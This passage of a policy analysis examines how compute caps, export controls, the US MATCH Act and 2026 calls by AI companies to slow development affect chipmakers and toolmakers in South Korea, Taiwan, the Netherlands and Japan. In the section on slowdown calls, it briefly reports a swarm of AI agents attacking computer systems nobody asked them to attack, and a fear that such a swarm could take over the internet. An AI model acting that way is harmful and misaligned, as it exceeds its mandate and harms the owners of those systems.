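The timing would be especially bad for ASML, which is adding 30% to its capacity and would be left with new production lines and few orders for them. Its planned supply won't fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and some customers have begun discussing purchases for 2029 and 2030 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). Its quarterly net profit reached about €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026).

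The same calculation would apply to Japanese toolmakers, although services may make up a different share of their income. Photoresist makers would lose future growth but keep most of their present sales.

Chipmakers might benefit from a capacity freeze for a few years. They could sell everything their existing factories made, at prices that rose with demand, and stop paying for expansion. A hypothetical memory maker with $100 billion in annual revenue and $40 billion in annual tool purchases would have about $27 billion more in cash each year if it cut those purchases by two thirds. ASML, which sells chipmaking tools, would lose revenue, so it would be on the opposite side of the proposal from memory makers such as Samsung.

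Chipmakers might still object, because a freeze would also lock in their market positions. Samsung couldn't overtake SK hynix in HBM or TSMC in contract manufacturing by adding capacity, and companies with half-finished factories would already have spent money on them. For a leader such as TSMC, though, protection from new rivals would be one of the attractions.

### A freeze on the stock of AI chips

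If the freeze applies to AI chips in data centers instead of to factories, chipmakers are in the same position as the toolmakers, because their sales consist of growth in the installed stock plus replacements. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that compute capacity had multiplied by 2.6 in a year, an increase of 160%. If owners also replace 20% of the original stock each year, an assumed rate, new chips equal 180% of that stock. A freeze leaves only the 20% that are replacements, so sales fall by 89%.

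A different growth rate hardly changes the answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year, which would make the loss 92%. The stock is growing so fast that nearly all sales are for expansion, whereas a third of tool sales in the factory example were replacements.

These percentages measure computing power, and physical production could fall even further. If a new chip is twice as powerful as the one it replaces, a data center can install only half as many under the ceiling. Owners might partly offset this drop by replacing chips sooner to save electricity. Even if they replaced half the stock every year, the loss would be about 76%.

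The quota rent wouldn't help chipmakers much either. The scarce asset would be working AI chips in data centers, so the rent would go to their owners, usually American cloud companies. Rental prices could soar while TSMC and SK hynix supplied almost no new accelerators or HBM. Memory makers could switch to ordinary DRAM, but if all of them did so at once, they would push down its price. Long-term supply agreements might delay the damage if customers had to honour them even when they couldn't install the chips.

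### Which countries would lose from each design

The table shows the likely effect of each limit over the first few years, assuming chips are in short supply when the limit begins. It separates the two kinds of freeze because they hurt different companies. The entries for Japan are the least certain because its producers sell such different products.

| Design | South Korea | Taiwan | Netherlands | Japan |
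|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Near zero for HBM; larger for ordinary memory and plants in China | Small while other customers are waiting | Small if barred DUV tools find buyers; otherwise up to $9 billion in sales | Mixed; depends on other buyers for each tool or material |
| Ceiling on training runs | Small at first; large if it slows demand for inference | Small at first; large if it slows demand for inference | Small unless chipmakers cancel expansion | Small unless chipmakers cancel expansion |
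| Ceiling on yearly output | Gain or loss, depending on elasticity and permits | Gain or loss; best placed if the limit applies to its own step | Loss, as chipmakers need fewer new tools | Loss for toolmakers; smaller loss for materials |
| Freeze on factory capacity | Possible gain from higher prices and lower investment | Possible gain, with protection from new rivals | About half of ASML's revenue in the example | Large loss for toolmakers; small loss for materials |
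| Freeze on installed AI chips | Very large loss of HBM sales | Very large loss in AI chips, packaging and servers | Large loss as expansion stops | Large loss for tools and testing; smaller for materials |

A freeze on installed chips would hurt South Korea and Taiwan most under almost any plausible assumptions. The ranking of the other limits depends much more on the assumptions. If the shortage ended, HBM barred from export would no longer have another buyer waiting, and an export control could cost the two economies more than a ceiling on training runs. If better models are the main reason customers buy more inference, the training ceiling could become the second most harmful limit.

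The cost of an output ceiling could vary the most. South Korea and Taiwan might earn more than they would without any limit if demand is inelastic and chipmakers hold the permits. If demand is elastic, or American cloud companies hold the permits, the same ceiling would cost them money every year. For the Netherlands, the replacement rate and the treatment of upgrades matter more, because ASML would lose from an output ceiling even if all its customers earned more.

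## How have the four governments responded to export controls?

Since 2019 all four governments have accepted most of the American export controls that affected them, usually after bargaining over the terms. The Netherlands and Japan wrote their own rules, which let them keep control of licensing decisions. South Korea sought exemptions for its companies' factories in China. In 2026 the Netherlands began to resist much more openly because of the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress. Dutch ministers' objections concern lost sales in China and the application of American law to Dutch companies' exports, not limits on AI.

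The table gives the main controls before that bill.

| Announced | Control | What it restricts | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | Dutch refusal to renew a licence | EUV machines for China | Mid-2019 |
| May 2020 | US rule on Huawei | Foreign-made chips for Huawei | September 2020 |
| 7 October 2022 | US chip and tool controls | Advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools for China | October 2022 |
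| 8 March 2023 | Dutch tool controls | Newer immersion DUV machines and some other tools | 1 September 2023 |
| 31 March 2023 | Japanese tool controls | 23 kinds of chipmaking tool | 23 July 2023 |
| 2 December 2024 | US memory and tool controls | HBM and more tools for China | 31 December 2024 for HBM |
| 13 January 2025 | US AI diffusion rule | AI chips for most of the world | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
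| 10 June 2025 | Taiwanese entity listing | Sensitive goods for Huawei, SMIC and others | June 2025 |

### How American law reaches foreign goods

A country can normally control only what leaves its own territory. The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control sales that never pass through it, such as Samsung's shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea to China. The rule applies US export law to a foreign-made item if the item, or the main equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software.

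For HBM, the rule works like this:

- A Korean factory makes the memory with tools that are American or that rely on American technology.
- The US Commerce Department therefore treats the finished memory as a product of American technology.
- The maker needs an American licence to sell it to a Chinese customer, even though the factory and the buyer are both outside the United States.
- If the maker sells without a licence, the United States can fine it or stop American suppliers from providing it with tools, parts and software.

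Companies comply because of the threat in the last step. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on the three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so a chipmaker would lose far more if it were cut off from them than if it gave up a Chinese customer. ASML is vulnerable too, since it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California.

Under a separate test, a foreign product bound for China usually falls under US law once controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, but for some chipmaking tools the threshold is zero.

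The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but it had little effect on the chip industry until 2020, when the Commerce Department applied it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made its last shipments that September. TSMC had earned about 14% of its 2019 revenue from Huawei. Its revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020 because other customers wanted the capacity, so Taiwan's government had little reason to oppose the rule.

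### Dutch and Japanese controls on tools

ASML needed a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to China, because EUV equipment was on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Dutch government granted a licence in 2018. American officials then lobbied against the sale for months, according to a January 2020 Reuters report, and the Dutch government let the licence lapse in mid-2019. It never announced a ban, but ASML has not shipped an EUV machine to China.

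The next round began in October 2022, when the United States barred American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell many of their tools, and the American companies complained that these foreign rivals would take their customers. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding. Within about two months, the Netherlands and Japan had announced controls that did not name China.

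In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments each imposed their own controls on goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement did not cover. The Dutch used an article of EU export law that allows national controls for reasons of public security. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore overstates the legal barrier when it argues that the two governments cannot control such goods on their own. But CSIS is probably right that another round of controls would take a long time and be unpopular at home.

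The 2023 controls cost ASML very little at first. Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy the machines that ASML could still legally sell them, and China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024.

In October 2023 the American government also started to control ASML's machines directly, by extending its rules to two older immersion DUV models when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the same two models. ASML called this a technical change, because it would now apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington. By tightening its own law, the Netherlands regained control of a decision that the United States had taken over.

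In the summer of 2024, American officials raised the possibility of using the foreign direct product rule against the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. When the United States issued new tool controls that December, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which already had similar rules, in return for their cooperation. South Korea and Taiwan did not get the same exemption. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced another extension of its own controls, to cover certain measuring and inspection tools.

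Dutch ministers defended their independence throughout this period. In late 2024 a member of parliament asked how the government would stop ASML from becoming a pawn in America's economic struggle with China. The government answered that the Netherlands makes its own decisions on national security, including export controls, according to the records of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. A few weeks later it extended its controls, ending up close to the American position despite its emphasis on sovereignty.

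### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea's main concern has been the memory plants that Samsung and SK hynix own in China, which need a steady supply of new tools and spare parts. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, it gave the two companies a one-year exemption. A year later, after long talks with Seoul, it replaced the exemption with an open-ended authorisation for approved plants.

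On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the authorisation would end for both companies on 31 December. It said it would still license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. After more negotiation, it approved the supply of tools for 2026. The plants stayed open, but their owners now depend on permission that lasts only 12 months.

The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused much less trouble between the US and South Korean governments, because American customers were waiting to buy the memory. South Korea's industry ministry said it expected limited damage.

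South Korea has therefore put most of its effort into protecting the assets that its companies cannot redirect, as the shortage model would predict. This approach also gives the United States leverage over South Korea, because Washington decides each year whether to renew the permission.

### Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan went beyond compliance in June 2025. Its trade administration added 601 entities from several countries to its list of buyers that need special scrutiny, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to export controlled high-technology goods to Huawei or SMIC.

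Taiwan had good reasons to act besides American pressure. Huawei and SMIC compete with Taiwanese companies and have recruited Taiwanese engineers, and the Chinese government claims the island as its territory. The direct cost was also low, because American rules had already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei.

In late 2024 TechInsights found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, and TSMC cut off the customer it suspected of passing the chips on. American politicians still worry about such indirect sales. In June 2026 two US senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

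Taiwan's listing shows that a government whose economy relies heavily on chips will voluntarily restrict some chip sales. But Taiwan lost hardly any income, and the restriction weakened a rival.

### The AI diffusion rule

The AI diffusion rule came closer than any other American measure to putting national compute caps into law. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule would have let eighteen close allies buy AI chips with few restrictions, and blocked almost all sales to countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The roughly 120 remaining countries would each have had a cap on the computing power they could import from 2025 to 2027.

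The rule measured a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A country in the middle group could import chips with a total score of 790 million, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Approved cloud companies and governments that signed security agreements with the United States could get more.

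The caps allowed large imports worldwide but were tight for a few ambitious buyers. If 120 countries had each used their full allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents, they would have imported 6 million in three years. Most had no plans to import that many, but Malaysia, India and the Gulf states did, and their data centers might have reached the limit quickly.

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan were in the top group, so they could keep buying AI chips. The rule did not limit how many they made. None of the four governments appears to have campaigned against it. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that month that the effect of the new American restrictions looked manageable. Nvidia, which stood to lose customers in the middle group, was the loudest industry opponent. The European Commission also objected, because the rule put some EU members in the top group and others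 in the middle.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have hurt American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

The four governments' calm reaction to this cap is weak evidence that they would accept other compute caps. They were exempt, and the cap limited the chips that other countries could install, so TSMC and the memory makers could expect to sell the same chips to American buyers. A cap that included the United States would have been a much harder test of the governments' willingness to accept limits.

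### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would force allies to copy American controls on chipmaking tools. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. Senators from both parties introduced a Senate version on 13 April, according to the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors.

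The full name stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. The timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is short:

- Within 60 days, American officials list the tools and Chinese factories that the act covers. Diplomats meanwhile ask allied governments to adopt the same controls.
- By day 150, officials either certify that every allied supplier country has done so or give Congress the names of those that haven't.
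- The Commerce Department must then control exports from the named countries itself. It can claim authority over their tools, restrict the American components inside them, or do both.
- Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the allied government is already taking concrete steps.

The act would expire after five years. American officials could lift the controls on a country that complied, but would have to restore them if that country later weakened its rules.

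The bill contains two main bans. One covers all of China and applies to tools that China cannot yet make in large numbers at comparable quality. These include every immersion DUV machine, however old, and the tools that make the vertical wiring in stacked memory, which China needs to produce its own HBM. The Dutch government can still license older immersion machines for Chinese factories that make ordinary chips.

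The other ban covers particular Chinese factories, including those of Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allied companies could not sell them anything the bill covers or service the machines they already have. Servicing includes repairs, remote software updates and staff training. Lithography machines need frequent maintenance, so the servicing ban could gradually reduce what Chinese factories make with equipment they bought legally years ago.

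The bill would also widen the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign tools that have any controlled American content or contain a chip presumed to come from a production line with American technology. Because nearly every modern machine contains chips and nearly every chip factory uses American tools, few chipmaking machines anywhere would fall outside the rule.

Supporters of the MATCH Act say it closes a gap between American and allied export controls, which the Washington advocacy group FDD Action calls an "allied gap" in its endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). They have a point, since a ban that applies only to American toolmakers mostly moves their Chinese sales to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The lead Senate sponsor, Republican Pete Ricketts, argues that keeping advanced tools out of China is necessary to stop it from building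 its own chip industry, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Dutch politicians noticed the bill almost immediately. On 10 April, a member of parliament from the right-wing party JA21 sent ministers formal questions about the bill's consequences for ASML. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026) contains the questions and the government's answers. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, has led the campaign since then.

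Sjoerdsma met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress in Washington on 23 June, and called it exceptional for a Dutch minister to take such concerns to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that this was the second visit by Dutch cabinet members about the bill in a short time.

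The Dutch government also tried cooperation. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains and tries to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. The Dutch hoped this would convince Congress that they were reliable partners who didn't need further restrictions, as Darroch explained in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026). Joining did not persuade the Match Act's sponsors to drop the bill.

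The dispute became much more urgent in November, when members of Congress tried to attach the bill to the defense act. Congress passes a defense act every year, so a controversial measure is far more likely to pass as part of it than alone. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the priority was now to get the bill out of the act, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

Parties across parliament supported ASML in a debate on 26 November, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma said the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the American government not to enforce it if it passed, as Stan reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). The American government would find that request difficult to grant, because the House text orders officials to act and allows only one short extension.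 But administrations sometimes leave laws unenforced, and a European official cited by 葉 says the White House has told Europeans that the bill is Congress's initiative.

Parliament then wrote to Congress. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) notes that the Dutch parliament rarely addresses another country's legislators so directly. In the letter, Parliament warned that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead that Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Parliament left some room for compromise, since it had asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026).

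Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have covered the dispute closely and have an interest in a split between the United States and its allies, but their accounts of the Dutch position match Dutch and other European reports.

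Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply essential parts of ASML's machines. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also offered closer coordination with the United States, provided it was between equals.

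### What ASML could lose

China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, down from the 27% that CSIS gives for 2025. Some reports put the 2025 share at nearly a third, probably because they count only machine sales, not services.

China's falling share of ASML's sales makes the country look less important to the company than it is. ASML's total sales in 2025, including services, were €32.7 billion, and 27% of that is about €8.8 billion. A fifth of the €44 billion to €45 billion it expects in 2026 is about €8.9 billion. On these figures, sales to China would barely change, while sales to everyone else would grow by nearly half.

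Darroch reported that the investment bank JP Morgan had cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% to account for the bill. If China would otherwise still have provided a fifth of ASML's revenue that year, the cut equals about half of the company's Chinese sales, after counting any replacement sales to other customers. That loss would be serious, but ASML would probably still be larger than it was in 2025.

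ASML has long argued that bans create competitors. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said in January 2023 that if Chinese companies could not buy its machines, they would develop their own. Some evidence supports this. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, although the machine had not yet made working chips. That month, according to CSIS, China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

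The argument is a weaker reason to reject this particular bill. China is already trying to replace foreign tools, and it would presumably continue if Congress did nothing. CSIS reports that Chinese companies meet only about 1% of the country's need for lithography machines. A ban would probably increase China's efforts, but it would take away machines that Chinese factories can't replace for years. ASML worries more about the long run, while the bill's supporters care most about the next few years of the AI race.

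CSIS also objects that if CXMT and YMTC could not maintain their machines, they would make less memory during a severe shortage, and everyone who buys memory would pay more. It adds that China could retaliate against the Netherlands, as it did in 2025 after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and the resulting shortage shut Honda factories as far away as Mexico. CSIS attributes the Dutch decision partly to American pressure, so Dutch ministers had recently seen that following Washington could bring damaging retaliation.

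### Why Japan and South Korea have been quieter

The Japanese toolmakers Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could also lose Chinese customers under the bill, and Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion DUV machines. Yet no Japanese minister seems to have led a public campaign like Sjoerdsma's, probably because Japan prefers to negotiate quietly, as it did before its 2023 controls. Japan also relies on the United States for its defense against China and has its own trade disputes with Beijing. In September 2026 it protested against Chinese measures that would limit its exports of an important chipmaking chemical, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking* (2026).

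South Korea has not fought the bill in public either, and it may benefit from it. The House text exempts existing factories in China whose owners are based elsewhere, which describes the plants of Samsung and SK hynix. The ban on servicing machines would hurt CXMT and YMTC, their Chinese competitors in memory. For South Korea, a law that let its companies' plants keep importing tools while their rivals' machines wore out would be better than the current yearly approvals.

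The exemption covers only existing factories, so Samsung and SK hynix could not count on it for new ones. Smaller Korean toolmakers that sell to Chinese chipmakers could also lose business. But South Korea's two largest chip companies have little reason to ask their government to fight Congress.

The bill matters less for Taiwan because TSMC's existing plant in Nanjing should qualify for the same exemption and Taiwan makes few of the tools on the list. All three governments might have objected privately, so their public silence does not prove that they approve of the bill.

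### The bill in December 2026

The bill had not become law by 8 December. Congress was due to vote on the defense act later that month, and Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf to hold more talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

American senators gave conflicting signals about the proposal's chances. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said that it was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). Jim Banks, a Republican, said that the defense act already contained export-control measures from Ricketts and others and urged the Senate to pass them quickly (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). A controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China had strengthened the case for tighter controls.

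A delay would help the Dutch, because bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the MATCH Act and seek votes again. If Congress passed the April text before Christmas, allies would have until about May 2027 to comply, or August with the extension. The final version could easily be narrower.

### Whether the boom changed the response

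Strong AI demand has made several export controls easier to accept, because other customers want the restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and would probably also buy many of ASML's immersion machines. If governments cared only about their companies' sales, the Dutch government should have been more relaxed about the controls in 2026 than in 2023.

The Dutch government reacted much more angrily to the MATCH Act than to earlier controls. The AI boom may have hardened its position by making ASML more valuable and more important to Europe's own AI plans. Sjoerdsma told parliament that Europe must not fall behind in chips. But the Act would also go much further than earlier controls. It would ban a whole class of machines and let Washington override Dutch licensing decisions. It would also end the servicing of machines in China, and ASML could not move that work to Taiwan or South Korea because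 the machines are already in Chinese factories.

The breadth of the bill and the loss of control over export policy therefore explain the Dutch reaction better than the boom does. The boom probably reduced the financial cost of complying, but it didn't lessen the loss of sovereignty. It is hard to be more certain because the bill and the record orders came in the same year.

The dispute over the MATCH Act is weak evidence of how the Netherlands would respond to a limit on AI. The act threatens ASML's sales to China, while a worldwide compute cap would mainly threaten its much larger sales elsewhere, so the Dutch could resist a cap even more fiercely. But their main complaint since November has been that one country is dictating the rules, and that complaint would not apply to a cap they had helped negotiate.

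## What happened when AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026?

Leading AI companies or their employees called four times in 2026 for slower development, or at least for the means to slow it. Chip shares fell sharply after the strongest call, in September, but memory makers saw no sign that customers were cutting orders. The most prominent opponents of these calls were President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

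These four calls are the closest available test of how chip producers react to efforts to slow AI itself. The MATCH Act threatens sales to one country, whereas a slower AI industry might need fewer chips everywhere. They are still a poor test, because none of them mainly aimed to cap chips or computing power.

### From an option to pause to a speed limit

The first call came on 4 June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May. They warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They therefore wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced models.

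Anthropic expected to slow down or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and outsiders could verify that they had. Favaro and Clark argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead. They admitted that verification would be hard, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A credible pause would need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

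The second call was a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that it had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies by the next day, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories included senior executives and staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Like the June post, the letter was about being able to slow down later.

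Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. The week before, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. ifeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026) reports that the resulting uproar pushed AI leaders to respond.

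In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

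The September plan had three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they can solve the problem of checking compliance.

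The aim of pacing was to gain perhaps a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. Amodei said it did not mean halting training. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly supported the idea.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also urged the US government to deny China advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. The plan's most concrete proposal on computing power was thus an export control, which would directly affect chip producers. The proposal added to support for restrictions affecting ASML that the Dutch government was already fighting in Congress.

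That demand also made the third step harder. China's foreign ministry objected to the call to curb Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei was asking for China's cooperation on safety while trying to deny it chips. The two aims may be compatible, but Beijing understandably paid more attention to the second.

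In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. The outline included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposed a speed limit, under which developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) treats this speed limit as a separate principle from the broader aim of pacing. Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable, and still wanted the United States to maintain its export controls.

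A developer could obey all these rules and keep buying chips. During a 90-day wait, its accelerators could do other work, including safety tests of the new model. The calls were therefore much milder for chipmakers than a freeze on installed chips or a ceiling on factory output would have been.

### How far chip shares fell

Investors still sold chip shares. The table shows two days that followed calls for restraint and, for comparison, two days in November when investors were worried about data centers instead. The KOSPI is South Korea's main share index.

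| Date | Main fear | Falls | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Weak AI demand, and Anthropic's post | KOSPI over 6% at one point; Samsung over 7%; SK hynix over 9% | Disappointing results from the US chip company Broadcom |
| 14 September | Slower AI development | KOSPI 3.3%; Samsung 4.1%; SK hynix 6.4%; TSMC 1.2%; ASML 6% | OpenAI's delayed share listing; oil prices; bond yields |
| 5 November | Tighter US regulation of data centers | KOSPI 5.28% | Other effects of the US midterm elections |
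| 6 November | Delays in building data centers | KOSPI over 8% at one point; Samsung and SK hynix about 10% | Fears left over from the day before |

The June fall is the hardest to interpret. Broadcom, which designs AI chips with large cloud companies, had just reported revenue slightly below expectations, and its shares fell more than 12%. Micron's fell more than 7% in the same American session. When trading opened in Seoul the next morning, the exchange had to suspend automated trading for five minutes. 券商中国's *暴跌、熔断！芯片巨头，崩了* (2026) describes both Broadcom's results and Anthropic's warning, but only Broadcom's results gave investors direct news about AI spending, since the warning was a post about a possible future pause.

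The September fall in chip stocks is better evidence, because many investors and reporters linked it to the calls for a slowdown. It also spread to every part of the supply chain. 樊 (2026), in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*, estimated that chip and AI hardware companies around the world lost more than $500 billion in market value in one day. Kioxia, the Japanese flash memory maker, fell 6.4%. The Dutch chip equipment makers ASM International and BE Semiconductor fell more than the memory makers, by 10% and 8.2%.

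#### Reading the price falls

Economists use event studies to estimate how a piece of news changed a company's value. They estimate how much the share price would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtract that from the actual change. The remainder, called the abnormal return, is the estimated effect of the news.

Comparing Samsung and SK hynix with the wider South Korean market is difficult because the two companies dominate its main index, the KOSPI. They made up more than 40% of it in June. If their share was 40% in September, split evenly, their average fall was about 5.2%, which accounts for 2.1 percentage points of the index's 3.3% fall. The other companies, with 60% of the index, account for the remaining 1.2 points, so they fell by about 2% on average. On this rough estimate, Samsung fell 2 points more than the rest of the market and SK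 hynix more than 4.

Even a precise figure would not show how harmful investors thought a slowdown would be, because a share price depends on both the size of a possible loss and its probability. If a real slowdown would halve SK hynix's value, an abnormal fall of 4.4% means that investors had raised the probability of a slowdown by about nine percentage points. If a slowdown would reduce the company's value by only a tenth, the same fall means a rise of 44 points.

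Other news also makes it hard to isolate the effect of Amodei's essay on prices. The essay came out on a Saturday, so Monday's prices reflected everything that had happened over the weekend. Altman had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, for safety reasons. That could worry investors who expected the listing to pay for more data centers, even if models kept improving at full speed. Higher oil prices and American bond yields had already made investors nervous. Some may have sold before the weekend, after the researchers' warnings.

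The large falls in toolmakers' shares make sense if investors expected chipmakers to expand more slowly, since tool orders depend heavily on that growth. But toolmakers would also lose sales from the controls on China that Amodei wanted. TSMC's small fall is consistent with its wider range of customers, although memory shares also tend to swing more than TSMC's on ordinary days.

#### The comparison with November

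The biggest fall of the four came without any new call to slow AI. On the night of 5 November, the main American chip index lost 12.25% amid concern about delays in building data centers. The next morning, three minutes into the session, the KOSPI had fallen so fast that the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, according to *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread* (Choi, 2026). The KOSPI dropped below 5,000 for the first time since January. *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix* (Park, 2026) attributed the selling to fears that AI investment was close to its peak.

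Investors worried about restraint as well as lost spending. Choi reported that the KOSPI fell 5.28% on 5 November because investors thought the Democrats' success in the midterm elections could bring tighter regulation of data centers. The drop was larger than the one Amodei's essay had caused.

Fears about data centers moved the market more than fears about models did, as one would expect if a limit on installing chips costs producers far more than a limit on training. But the pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only a few days to compare and each has several possible explanations. The table also exaggerates some of the differences, because the KOSPI falls on 6 November and 5 June are from early trading, while those on 14 September and 5 November are for the full day.

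Share prices are also a poor guide to what governments will do. They reflect expected losses to shareholders, many of whom live abroad, but not the losses of most workers and suppliers. A finance minister might ignore a 4% fall in Samsung's shares, or might see it as a warning about next year's tax revenue.

### Why orders did not fall

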